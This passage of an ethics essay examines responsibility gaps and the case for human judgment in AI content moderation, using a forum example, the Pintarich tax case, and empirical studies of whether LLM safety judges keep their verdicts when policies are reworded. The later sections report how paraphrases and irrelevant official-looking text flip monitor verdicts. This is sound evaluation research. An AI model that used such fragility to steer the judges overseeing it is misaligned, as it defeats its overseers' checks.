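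Goetze, in *Mind the Gap*, makes the related argument that computing professionals must take responsibility for their systems even when they don't deserve blame. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, describes a more limited view that Elinor Mason developed for unconscious bias. Mason thinks that people can take responsibility for acts they did not fully control, as long as the acts are genuinely their own, and that they have reason to do so if they value a good relationship with the person affected. Her view fits a friend who has made a thoughtless remark, but it is less clear that it fits a forum's head of moderation when a model has deleted a stranger's post.

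Suppose the head of moderation does publish a signed statement that she answers for every automated deletion, and the author of the press release writes to her. She might read the post, decide that the line about the queue is affectionate, and restore it. Or she might decide that it is contemptuous of believers, and explain why. Either way, the author gets a judgment from a person who is prepared to defend it. But she might also just forward the model's rationale with her regrets. Her public statement would be the same in all three cases. It obliges her to consider the post, but she has no view of her own to defend unless she does so.

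She must also be able to keep the promise. At ten minutes per complaint, she can handle 48 in an eight-hour day, or about 10,500 in a working year of 220 days. That is plenty for the forum but far too few for a large platform, where she would have to share the work with people who can make such judgments themselves.

A declaration of responsibility made afterwards can also be false. Michael McDonald was willing to take responsibility for cancelling the humanities grants, but that did not make the judgments his.

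### Living with gaps

Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but thinks no one needs to worry about the gaps. According to Gogoshin, he points out that the law can justify sanctions by their future effects, without claiming that anyone deserves to suffer, and that such sanctions can satisfy the public's desire for justice. For example, a regulator could fine the forum for each wrongful deletion simply to make it more careful.

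*Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* replies that this position is unstable, because it makes no more sense to speak of responsibility gaps that leave everyone unmoved than of calamities that bother nobody. This objection depends heavily on the word "gap", because Königs could say instead that responsibility is merely absent and keep the rest of his view.

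Gogoshin also accepts that there are gaps, but thinks philosophers have overrated the blame that would fill them. Blame is often harmful, in Gogoshin's view, and its benefits may be achievable without it. The proposed benefits Gogoshin surveys include discouraging wrongdoing, making people more sensitive to moral reasons, letting victims protest, and repairing relationships. A fine could discourage careless deletion even if no one is blameworthy, and the person whose post was deleted can protest to whoever runs the forum.

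One function in Gogoshin's survey is harder to replace. According to Victoria McGeer, people use blame, and replies to it, to discover and negotiate what they owe one another as circumstances change. When a moderator tells the author that she went too far, and the author answers that half the congregation laughed, they are working out what "demean" should mean on that forum. The moderator may change her mind, or the author may see how the joke sounded to someone else. If the author can only appeal to the same model, the forum may get fewer complaints, but nobody there learns from them. Gogoshin concludes that the nature of moral decision-making matters more in AI than responsibility does. That is a good reason to ask who judged the press release, as well as who is to blame for deleting it.

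### Relief from tragic choices

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He starts from tragic choices, in which a person cannot meet all of their obligations. A doctor who can save only one of two patients will fail somebody whatever she does.

Danaher follows Williams in comparing such conflicts to conflicts of desire rather than conflicts of belief. A man who believes he married on a Friday gives up the belief when the calendar shows it was a Saturday. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and chooses Aruba, he may still wish he had seen New York. The doctor's obligation to the patient she didn't save similarly stays with her.

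People facing a tragic choice may pretend it isn't tragic, make it and live with the guilt, or pass it to somebody else. Passing it on usually just moves the burden. Danaher's example is Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that others don't have to. A machine doesn't feel distress, so delegating to it causes less of it. But Danaher thinks people get this benefit only if they don't then trace the choice back to whoever delegated it. He limits the argument to tragic choices and to reliable systems that engage with the conflicting values. He also wants open discussion before anyone delegates, and warns that people who delegate too often may lose their capacity for moral judgment.

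This has some merit at the forum, where a search for somebody to blame could easily end with the overworked reviewer because her name is on the appeal. Danaher cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a similar problem with automated driving, where users get blamed for systems they had no say in designing. The reviewer would be safer if everyone accepted that nobody deserves blame for a reasonable decision in a hard case.

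The example of the content moderators supports less than it seems to, because a model can spare them distress without creating a responsibility gap. Much of their distress comes from seeing violence and abuse, and such posts seldom present a hard choice. Everybody at the forum agrees that a video of a murder should come down, so the owners can let a model remove it and gladly answer for the removal.

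The press release is closer to a tragic choice. Members have a claim to mock a church, and believers have a claim not to be sneered at, so a careful moderator might regret either decision. She shouldn't be blamed for either choice, but the owners can promise her that without installing a model. Installing one also means that nobody has to decide, which relieves the moderator. The author still loses her post, and she no longer has a person to argue with.

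Danaher compares delegation to two farmers taking a dispute about a field to an arbitrator. The arbitrator spares them a difficult moral argument and gives them a result that both can accept. But the farmers hand over their own dispute, whereas the forum's owners hand over a decision about somebody else's words. The arbitrator also remains responsible for judging the case well.

The amount of relief matters too. A moderator who spent two minutes on each of the 400 harmless posts that the model flags in a year would need about 13 hours, plus time for the posts that did break the rule. That is a small burden compared with 400 false accusations. A moderator on a large platform who decides hundreds of painful cases a day has a much stronger claim to relief, although shorter shifts and more colleagues would also help her.

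Danaher considers the objection that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore, because designers have to write the trade-off down. He partly agrees, but says designers can also build systems that hide how they weigh competing values, and thinks this is sometimes better. A forum can hide its trade-off by writing "demean" in its rules and leaving the rest to the model. The owners then avoid arguing about whether satirists or believers should give way. But the author of a post can't find out which of her interests they were willing to sacrifice, and future authors don't know what they may write.

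He also recognizes that people could call any awkward decision tragic to avoid answering for it, and wants them to show beforehand that it really is tragic. DOGE could not have shown this for the humanities grants, because the money had already been awarded and officials weren't choosing which of two deserving projects to save.

Danaher's argument is more persuasive when somebody has to divide scarce resources. Suppose a funder receives sixty excellent applications and can pay for forty. Twenty scholars will lose income they may badly need, and panel members could reasonably want to be spared the choice. If the applications are equally good, the funder could let a computer draw lots and honestly tell the losers they were unlucky. But when the forum closes a trader's account for contempt towards believers, she may lose her income and her good reputation among her customers. The forum can't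 tell her she was merely unlucky, because it has accused her of contempt.

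## The view that a person must judge each case

Suppose that the trader's posts really were contemptuous of believers, that the owners would have closed her account if they had judged the case themselves, and that the head of moderation has promised to answer for the decision. The decision is right and somebody is responsible for it, but nobody has read the posts. Some philosophers and lawyers think the forum has still wronged her, because a person should consider what she wrote before the forum condemns her for it.

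Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), among others, look for reasons to keep human judgment that would hold even if a machine never erred. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, they expect the more common argument, that people should check machines because people catch mistakes, to "wear thin" as machines improve.

### Right verdicts for no reason

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, object even to an autonomous weapon that always picks a legitimate target. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

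1. In serious moral matters, people should do the right thing for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires some attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So something is morally wrong when a machine decides a serious moral matter, even if it decides correctly.

They support the claim about right reasons with the example of a soldier who fights in a just war because he hates the enemy's race. His motive matters even though he kills only people the laws of war allow him to kill. They think a machine is more like a sociopathic soldier, who feels nothing about killing. Armies inevitably let in a few such people, but deliberately recruiting large numbers of them would be harder to justify.

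The claim that machines lack the right attitudes is more open to dispute. List, for example, defines agency by what a system does, and on his account a machine could have beliefs and goals.

Purves and colleagues think other considerations can outweigh this objection, for instance if machines made far fewer moral mistakes than soldiers. They accept that the objection applies to a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians but not to an ordinary landmine, because only the first selects whom to kill. The first may still be better to use.

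Deleting a joke is much less serious than killing someone, so the argument is somewhat weaker when applied to the forum. The racist soldier is also disturbing partly because he has a bad motive, and a model has none. But the argument still fits one feature of the forum's verdicts. Telling someone that she has shown contempt for other people normally expresses disapproval, yet nobody disapproves of her post when the model returns "violates" and the software sends the notice.

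### Attention to the particular case

Suppose the author of the mock press release is the organist of the church she mocks, and wrote it for the parish's fundraising evening. She is one of the people in the queue, and the others are her friends. The forum's policy doesn't mention organists, but a moderator who learned these facts would see at once that the release might be self-mockery rather than a sneer.

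Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues for human judgment on the basis of individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalizing from them. Binns reasons that a just decision sometimes depends on a feature nobody thought of beforehand, whereas a general rule, or a pattern learned from past cases, fixes in advance which features count. So somebody has to look at the case itself and decide what matters in it, and Binns argues that only human judgment can do this in a meaningful way.

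In Australia's aged care system, a human assessor examines each person and enters the findings into a program that calculates the support package, according to *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, a policy paper by a member of parliament (Chaney, 2026). Neither the assessor nor a later reviewer can override the result. The reviewer can only reassess the person and enter the new findings. So if someone has a need that doesn't fit any of the program's fields, an assessor or reviewer who notices it can't adjust the package to meet it. Chaney notes that the program may use fixed rules rather than AI.

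The argument is weaker against a language model than against a calculator of this kind. *Street-Level Algorithms* criticizes algorithms for making illogical decisions in new or extenuating circumstances, but a language model can respond to a circumstance that nobody listed if it appears in the prompt. If the prompt mentioned the organist and the fundraising evening, a good model might well answer "does not violate". A moderator also draws on her experience, which weakens the objection that the model is only extending patterns from its training.

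A moderator can also ask the author what she meant and tell the owners that their rule gives a bad result in this case. The owners could let a model do some of this too, so the argument supports giving whoever decides the case enough information and freedom to respond to it. Many organizations don't give their models this information and freedom, and some don't give them to their staff either.

Individual justice can conflict with consistency and non-discrimination. If a moderator spares the organist, another member who posted the same joke may ask why he got a warning. Binns discusses this tension and warns that making human judgment available to only some people may create a further injustice.

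### Judging and being judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their argument on democratic equality. They think citizens who make decisions about others should be subject to the same kind of decision, so that the two sides could in principle change places, which they call role-reversibility. A machine can't change places with the person it judges, so its verdict lacks this kind of equality even if the verdict is correct.

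Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury, and they conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. A juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God go I", because a jury could one day try her too. She and the defendant live under the same law and take part in governing themselves, so she is more than an expert on guilt.

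Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add in a sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. The forum's owners could tell the model to let every first offence go, but that would just be a lenient rule. A moderator shows mercy when she could justly ban a member but thinks about his situation and decides not to.

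Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves, and that a system with AI judges might achieve the same things in other ways. For instance, role-reversibility might mainly keep judges from being careless with other people's lives, and careful testing and strict supervision might serve that purpose for a machine. This reply is less convincing if people value role-reversibility as a form of equality and not only for its effects.

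Even if the argument works for juries, it covers only moderators who are subject to the rules they apply. Another volunteer may apply the rule against demeaning believers to a volunteer who posts on the forum every day, but a contractor who has never posted there is not subject to it. The argument therefore gives the forum a reason to prefer its own members as moderators over both the contractor and the model.

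### What communities learn by applying their own rules

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, are particularly concerned about communities that run themselves in this way. They conclude that language models should only assist people's decisions or supplement their deliberation, because moderation should be open to challenge and a model cannot take the necessary responsibility for what it does.

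That reason alone doesn't explain why a person must make each decision. A thermostat can't take responsibility for the heating, but a landlord can. Likewise, if the forum's owners answer for the model's verdicts, members have somebody to challenge.

Neumann and colleagues have a better argument, about what volunteer moderators lose. The moderators write the rules, argue about hard cases and revise the rules as the community changes. If a model takes over applying the rules, the moderators gradually lose the knowledge that made them good at writing them. They may also start to word the rules so that the model applies them correctly. The community's norms would then depend partly on which rules a model can apply, and would shift whenever the model changed.

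This prediction is plausible for the forum, though Neumann and colleagues report no measurements of it. Volunteers who have argued over fifty jokes about churches know why they wrote "demean" and not "insult". In five years, new volunteers who have only read a model's weekly totals might not know. But this argument doesn't require a person to judge every case. The volunteers could keep their skills by discussing a few dozen difficult posts a month and leaving the rest to the model.

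### Taking a moral verdict on trust

A reviewer may uphold the model's verdicts simply because they are usually correct. Philosophers call this moral deference when it concerns moral questions. They disagree about whether it is objectionable, though hardly anyone objects to taking a pharmacist's word about a dose.

Alison Hills argued in 2009 that moral questions are different, because people should try to understand why an act is wrong as well as know that it is. In her example, Eleanor begins to wonder about eating meat, asks a reliable friend, and accepts the friend's answer that it is wrong without further thought. She may now know that it is wrong, but she can't explain why in her own words or apply the explanation to a similar question.

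Paulina Sliwa defended moral deference in 2012, pointing out that people regularly ask for moral advice and are often wise to, for instance when they suspect that self-interest is distorting their judgment. In 2014 David Enoch argued that people should sometimes defer because it lowers the risk of doing wrong. He imagined a man who tends to support his country's wars at first and regret it later, while his friend judges them correctly from the start. If the man ignores his friend about the next war so that he can make up his own mind, he knowingly puts other people at greater risk for the sake of his own moral achievement.

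To defer, in this sense, is to believe something on another's word. The forum's owners don't defer when they install the model, because they have never heard of the mock press release and so have no belief about it. The reviewer defers if she believes the post is demeaning because the model labelled it so. The forum comes close to deferring when it tells the author, based only on the label, that she demeaned people.

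Enoch's argument still partly supports the owners. The man in his example trusts his friend because he has come to agree with the friend's past judgments, and the owners can likewise compare the model's verdicts with their own considered ones. If the model makes fewer false accusations than moderators would, it would be odd to keep the moderators to preserve the forum's moral understanding, since more people would be falsely accused and have their jokes deleted.

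Hills's concern becomes pressing when a post's author asks for an explanation, because a reviewer who took the verdict on trust has none of her own to give. The owners might remove the line about the queue to test the model, and the same change would test the reviewer's understanding. She could say whether the post should now stay up, and why, if she understood the verdict, but if she had only deferred to the model she would have to run it again. The judgment is still her own, though, if she treats the model's rationale as advice and checks it against the post.

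### A letter that nobody had read

In administrative law, whether a decision was made can depend on whether anyone thought about the case. The Federal Court of Australia considered this issue in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, a tax official, keyed some details into a template, which generated a letter offering to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, described as including interest. Celantano didn't read the letter before it went out. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time, but in 2016 the tax office decided to waive only part of the interest.

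All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would clear the whole debt. Pintarich still lost, two to one. Judges Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and some outward expression of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he had no power to waive that amount, so nobody had made the decision stated in the letter.

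Judge Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions usually involve human thought, but wrote that this "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would take the result to be a decision. Kerr saw no reason to treat the case differently from one in which Celantano had dictated a letter and signed a mistyped version without checking it. He thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown a letter by showing that they had meant something else.

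The majority admitted that the outcome might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare. Kerr doubted they would be rare, given how much government departments already automate. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, cites a count of 29 provisions that expressly let computers make decisions for 11 federal agencies. In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* reports that the tax office has since endorsed the majority's test.

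The majority's test rewarded the Australian tax office for not exercising human judgment, even though the test may look like a defence of it. The office was able to disown its own letter, whereas Judge McMahon refused to let the US government disown ChatGPT's answers. A rule would protect people better if it let them hold an organization to its automated letters and demand that a person reconsider the unfavourable ones.

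The ruling might not apply to the typical model classifier, because an agency that installs one intends its labels to take effect, whereas Celantano never meant to send the sentence about interest. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a Nevada plan in which AI drafts rulings on disputed unemployment benefits and a human referee signs the ones they agree with, which would cut the work "from three hours to five minutes". Five minutes may be enough for a referee to reach a conclusion about a simple claim. But a referee who signed without reading would be in much the same position as Celantano, and on the majority's reasoning, a claimant who won might have no decision to rely on.

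### The case against a general right

Many governments have endorsed some right to a human decision. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to choose a human decision-maker instead, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions. Only the last would ensure that a person judges every case from the start.

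Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds no general justification for such a right. He considers accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the complaint that machines don't reason or treat people individually, and harm to society at large. He also thinks the line between human and machine decisions is blurred, because people design and train the machine. On his account, the real dispute is about when people are involved. Supporters of individual justice can accept this and reply that the timing matters, since nobody can respond to the organist's circumstances before she has written her post.

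Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He recalls that, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a very effective tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human decisions, which found far fewer. The residents gained nothing from having a person choose where to dig. He also discusses a woman whom an automated background check wrongly flagged, and who was refused housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into it. A more accurate check would have spared her the trouble.

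Huq's proposal is harder to apply to value judgments. A tool that predicts whether defendants will miss court is well calibrated if, among those it gives a 20 percent chance, about 20 percent do miss it. No later event shows whether a joke was contemptuous, so the forum can only calibrate its model against people's verdicts on similar jokes. Even his proposal would therefore require people to judge many of the forum's cases, though not every one.

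Another objection is that human moderation often falls far short of the ideal. A moderator who reviews 600 posts in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, and many moderators have only a few seconds for each image. They usually have to follow a fixed manual and may delete a post only because the manual says so. Such a moderator has no time to find out that the author is an organist, and may never have used the platform. Replacing that moderator with a model might lose very little of what the three arguments are meant to protect.

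Solove and Matsumi (2024) call the general form of this objection the "Awful Human Argument", and are sceptical of it for decisions about people because algorithms change the nature of those decisions. One could also respond to bad working conditions by improving them. If the forum gets 5,000 posts a day, reading each for two minutes would take about 167 hours, or the work of 21 full-time moderators. But if the model flags 100 of them, one moderator could read those in under three and a half hours. A person could then make every decision to delete a post. A believer who reports a sneer that the model has cleared would still get no human judgment, which is the kind of unevenness Binns warns about.

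### Which cases need a person

The view is strongest for criminal trials. A conviction condemns a particular person, the penalty may be severe, the defendant may have an excuse that no legislator foresaw, and the jurors live under the same law. Closing the trader's account is similar in that the stakes for her are high and she may be able to explain posts that look contemptuous out of context. The forum closes few accounts, so it has little reason not to have a person read her posts first.

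The mock press release is a less clear case. If a moderator reads it on appeal and is free to restore it, the author gets individual attention, but only after the forum has accused her of demeaning someone. The owners could instead have the software hide the post and tell her only that a moderator will read it. That would delay some harmless jokes by a few hours, but a person would decide whether to accuse her.

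The view is weak when someone posts the same advertisement for counterfeit watches 400 times. Unusual circumstances are unlikely to excuse the posts, and the spammer has little reason to complain that nobody judged each copy separately. The view is weaker still for a video of a murder, because more people see it while it waits for a moderator. A model can also move a post about Easter music to the forum's religion section without a person's review, since the move doesn't condemn anybody. The forum can leave such cases to the model because they require hardly any judgment. How many other cases it can leave to the model depends partly on how far its policy text settles the verdict.

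## Does the wording of a policy decide the verdict?

Suppose the forum's owners reword a rule from "Members must not demean people for their religion" to "Demeaning people for their religion is prohibited", without intending to change its meaning. The software should delete the same posts as before. A month later, they decide the rule is too strict and change it to "Members should avoid seriously demeaning people for their religion". The software should now keep some posts it would have deleted, but it shouldn't delete any it would have kept.

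If the policy text conveys its owners' judgment to the model, the verdicts should change when the policy's meaning changes but not when only its phrasing does. The model has to pass both tests, because rewording would never affect a model that ignored the policy, and a model that reacted to every comma would also react to a softer rule. The tracking condition for human control already requires verdicts to follow changes in meaning, but a separate check is needed to show that they stay the same when the policy is rephrased.

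### A two-sided test

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran both halves on models that judge the conduct of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software, such as sending emails or running code. The judge reads a written safety policy and a record of what the agent did, then answers "safe" or "unsafe". Developers rely on these verdicts when they rank agents and decide whether to deploy them.

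Weng and colleagues drew 500 records from two public collections, ASSEBench and R-Judge. People had labelled each ASSEBench record twice, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one. The researchers called a record clear if its two labels agreed and ambiguous if they differed, and took 150 of each. The 200 R-Judge records have only one label each, so they fall into neither group. Four small, cheap models served as judges. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 records, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 200 each, and Gemini 3 Flash judged 300, of which 245 gave usable results.

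The policy listed six kinds of unsafe conduct, such as helping with illegal activity or sharing a user's data without authorization. A further model rewrote it in several ways. Some rewrites were supposed to keep the meaning. They changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), or moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared these rewrites with the original on six points:

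- how strongly the policy forbids something
- which conduct it covers
- which exceptions it allows
- who has to justify the conduct
- what the judge should decide when in doubt
- how serious a risk must be to count

A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. Ninety-seven percent passed on the first attempt, and the model redid the others until they passed.

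Other rewrites deliberately changed the meaning, for example by softening "must not" to "should avoid". In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one on the same six subjects. Under the strict policy, the judge was supposed to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, while under the lenient one it was supposed to lean towards "safe".

### Subtracting chance

Since two runs of the same prompt can disagree, a reversal after a rewrite may have nothing to do with the rewrite. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each original prompt three times at temperature zero and counted how often two of the runs disagreed. They call this rate jitter. The excess flip rate for a kind of rewrite *T* is then

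Δ(*T*) = *P*(flip after *T*) − *P*(flip on a rerun)

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, of which 4 flip on a rerun and 11 flip after a rewrite. The excess is 11 − 4 = 7 percentage points, so the rewrite caused about seven of the eleven flips, but we can't tell which seven.

The correction makes a large difference for GPT-5.4-mini. The model reversed about 8 percent of its verdicts after an equivalent rewrite, but it also reversed 6.8 percent when rerun with no changes.

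### What moved the verdicts

The first and last numeric columns of the table give the percentage of verdicts that flipped, and the columns between them give excess flips in percentage points. The last row gives results for a larger model that the researchers tested separately.

| Judge | Rerun | New sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | All equivalent rewrites | "Must not" softened | Strict to lenient |
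|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 59.0 |

Switching from the strict to the lenient policy flipped between 32 and 71 percent of the small judges' verdicts. Of those 398 flips, 397 went from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges respond to what the policy means, and in the right direction.

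Phrasing also affects their verdicts. For every small judge except GPT-5.4-mini, the overall excess of flips after equivalent rewrites was too large to explain by chance. Weng and colleagues' headline figure is 9.1 points, for DeepSeek after the exceptions were moved, but Gemini's excess was higher, at 10.4 points, after the sentence structure was changed. Gemini also returned many answers the software could not read. Counting those as flips raises its overall excess from 7.6 to 26.6 points.

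Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges react to real changes and to meaningless ones "with comparable strength". That doesn't fit the strict-to-lenient switch well, since it moved several times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewrite did. It fits the smaller change better. For all four small judges, softening "must not" to "should avoid" produced fewer excess flips than moving the exceptions. Owners who made a modest amendment and moved the exceptions at the same time couldn't tell from the number of changed verdicts which edit the model had responded to. A softer rule should matter only for cases near the line, though, and the annotators thought that about 30 percent of the rewrites intended to shift the meaning had left it unchanged.

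By definition, the people who labelled the clear cases gave the same answer under a strict and a lenient standard. On those cases, the small judges reversed between 30 and 68 percent of their verdicts when the policy changed from strict to lenient. The comparison is rough because the two standards for people were not the policies the judges read. But it suggests that an instruction about what to do "when in doubt" can change a model's verdict where a person would have had no doubt. If the forum's owners softened their rule a little, the forum might become much more lenient.

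### Flips on clear cases

Between 18 and 43 percent of the flips the researchers observed were on clear cases after equivalent rewrites. The share of all verdicts is much smaller if few verdicts flip. For example, if 60 of a judge's 1,000 verdicts flip, 43 percent of those flips is about 26, or 2.6 percent of the verdicts. Some of these flips might also have happened on a rerun with the same wording.

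On the clear cases alone, excess flips came to 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Claude Haiku, 3.7 for DeepSeek and 6.5 for Gemini's readable answers. The first three judges had almost the same excess on ambiguous cases (3.8, 4.0 and 3.3). If rewording changes verdicts on clear cases as often as on ambiguous ones, a forum that lets the model handle clear posts and sends only ambiguous ones to a moderator will miss many of those changes.

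In one of the clear cases that flipped, an agent had republished material from a public health website in a blog post. Both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek classified the case as "safe" three times under the original policy, and again after a change of sentence structure, when it described the work as "benign". After the synonym rewrite it classified the case as "unsafe", on the grounds that the website claimed copyright and the agent had not checked that it was authorized to use the text. After the exceptions were moved, the verdict was again "unsafe", but the reason given was the rule against sharing private or confidential information, although the text came from a public page.

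Either verdict is defensible, and a copyright lawyer might prefer "unsafe". But if the wordings are equivalent, the policy's meaning didn't determine the verdict.

The rewritten policies may not be exactly equivalent to the originals. As an example of a synonym rewrite, Weng and colleagues change "share private information without verified authorization" to "disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent". An employer can authorize the disclosure of a file without the consent of the person it describes, so a careful reader might judge some cases differently under the two wordings. Some of the changes in verdict that were treated as meaningless may therefore have been responses to small differences that the annotators overlooked. Those changes would not be model errors, but policy owners who would have accepted either wording still didn't decide the cases.

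### A larger model and a different policy

GPT-5.6-sol, the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, did much better. On 200 cases, equivalent rewrites flipped no more of its verdicts than reruns did, while the switch to the lenient policy flipped 118, all towards "safe". Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile" on their own score for a judge's reliability. The score starts at 1 and falls with excess flips, with flips in the wrong direction, and with the share of flips after equivalent rewrites that fall on clear cases. GPT-5.6-sol lost nothing on the first two counts, but its 31 percent share on the third took off about 0.46. Since equivalent rewrites added no flips overall, chance alone could account for that share. The model's main weakness is that about one in sixteen of its verdicts changes on an identical rerun, which better drafting won't fix.

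The forum's owners would have to test the small models on their own rules to find the steadiest one, because the ranking can change with the policy. When the researchers wrote a second policy with a different structure and tried it on 150 records, GPT-5.4-mini's excess rose from 1.1 to 6.1 points and Claude Haiku's fell from 3.6 to 0.5.

They should also be careful about what else they paste into the prompt. Weng and colleagues added a version number and a note about a review to the policy, neither of which bears on an agent's conduct. Between 2.5 and 10.5 percent of the small judges' verdicts flipped. Some would have flipped on a rerun anyway, but chance doesn't explain why 35 of the 43 flips went from "safe" to "unsafe". Official-looking text may resemble the strict documents the models trained on.

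### Tests on posts and users' requests

The evidence on content moderation is older or less controlled. Palla and colleagues tested several versions of the same policy on 2,115 playlist requests, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They altered the punctuation, shortened the text, padded it, or arranged it in sections with bullet points. The version with sections and bullet points was the most accurate and the padded one the least. The versions with altered punctuation and shortened text were almost equally accurate, at 78.90 and 78.97 percent, yet they gave different answers to some requests. Two versions that are each wrong on 21 percent of requests could be wrong on the same ones, or could disagree on as many as 42 percent. Palla and colleagues did not publish how many verdicts changed between versions, or how many would have changed if the same version were run again.

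Newer tests suggest that a lot depends on the model. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) reworded the moderation instruction for several small open models and tested them on harmless requests that look dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97 percent of these requests under the original instruction and 49 percent under the paraphrase. Qwen2.5-7B went from 21 to 24 percent, and Gemma-2-9B from 34 to 35. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" did more harm. On a set of moral judgments, the share of wrongful acts that Gemma missed rose from 6 to 46 percent. No annotators certified that Hu's paraphrase kept the original meaning, but the choice between the letters A and B seems unlikely to carry any meaning.

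Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, found much more stability on real posts from the social network Bluesky. They gave models either a brief description of each forbidden category or fuller versions of the policy, up to about 3,000 words. Between 95 and 96 percent of the verdicts stayed the same, but the detailed rules roughly halved the rate at which models flagged posts. Agreement stayed high because most posts are harmless under any version of the policy. If a model flags 80 posts in 1,000 under the short policy and 40 of the same posts under the long one, 96 percent of its verdicts are unchanged, but half the posts it flagged under the short policy are no longer flagged.

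This counts in favour of written policies, since more detailed rules ought to change some verdicts, and in this test they brought the models closer to the human labels. But added text doesn't always affect only the intended cases. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. Annotators from those groups had judged which uses were reclaimed and which were derogatory. When the researchers told Google's moderation model ShieldGemma that reclaimed language is not a violation, its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for the reclaimed uses and 0.06 for the derogatory ones. The model's results improved because it had been flagging too much, but it had become more lenient towards both kinds of use and no better at telling them apart.

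The forum could run into the same problem. If the policy writer adds a sentence permitting affectionate teasing, the model may spare the organist's press release but also become more lenient towards people who despise churchgoers. The owners would notice only if they tested the new sentence on sneers as well as jokes. They also can't assume that the next model will react the same way. In Chance and Chang's test, added definitions moved GPT-4o and Gemma 2 towards the annotators' judgments, and moved Llama 3 and WildChat away from them. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, found similarly mixed effects with three small models. Fuller definitions of hate speech sometimes led a model to miss fewer hateful posts and sometimes to flag fewer harmless ones.

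Deleting a rule tests this more cleanly. *LPG* (2026) removed only the rule that a piece of content had broken and left the rest of the policy in place, so that the right answer became "safe". The small model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64 percent of cases, or 82 percent if it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specially for this kind of work, changed its verdict in only 36 percent, apparently because it kept applying a default standard. Developers can train models to avoid this. *SingGuard* (2026) trained a moderation model on edited rules and relabelled the same content to match, so that the model could succeed in training only by using the rules it was given.

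### How people compare

Human moderators might also be sensitive to phrasing. Weng and colleagues had people certify the rewrites but didn't ask them to judge the 500 records under each version, so the results don't show whether people would have changed their verdicts less often.

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest comparison. The researchers had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions and basic instructions the same, but varied whether a model answered both questions together or separately, saw one tweet or six at a time, and stated its confidence. Across all combinations of model and task design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53 percent.

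Human raters had labelled the same tweets under five versions of the task. Their rate of hate speech labels had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across versions, compared with 5.1 for the models. For offensive language, the figures were 3.3 and 4.6. The models were therefore 1.4 to 1.9 times as sensitive to the set-up as people were, though people and models were given different versions. Because people's labels also vary with the set-up, it would be unfair to expect the models to be perfectly consistent when no team of moderators is.

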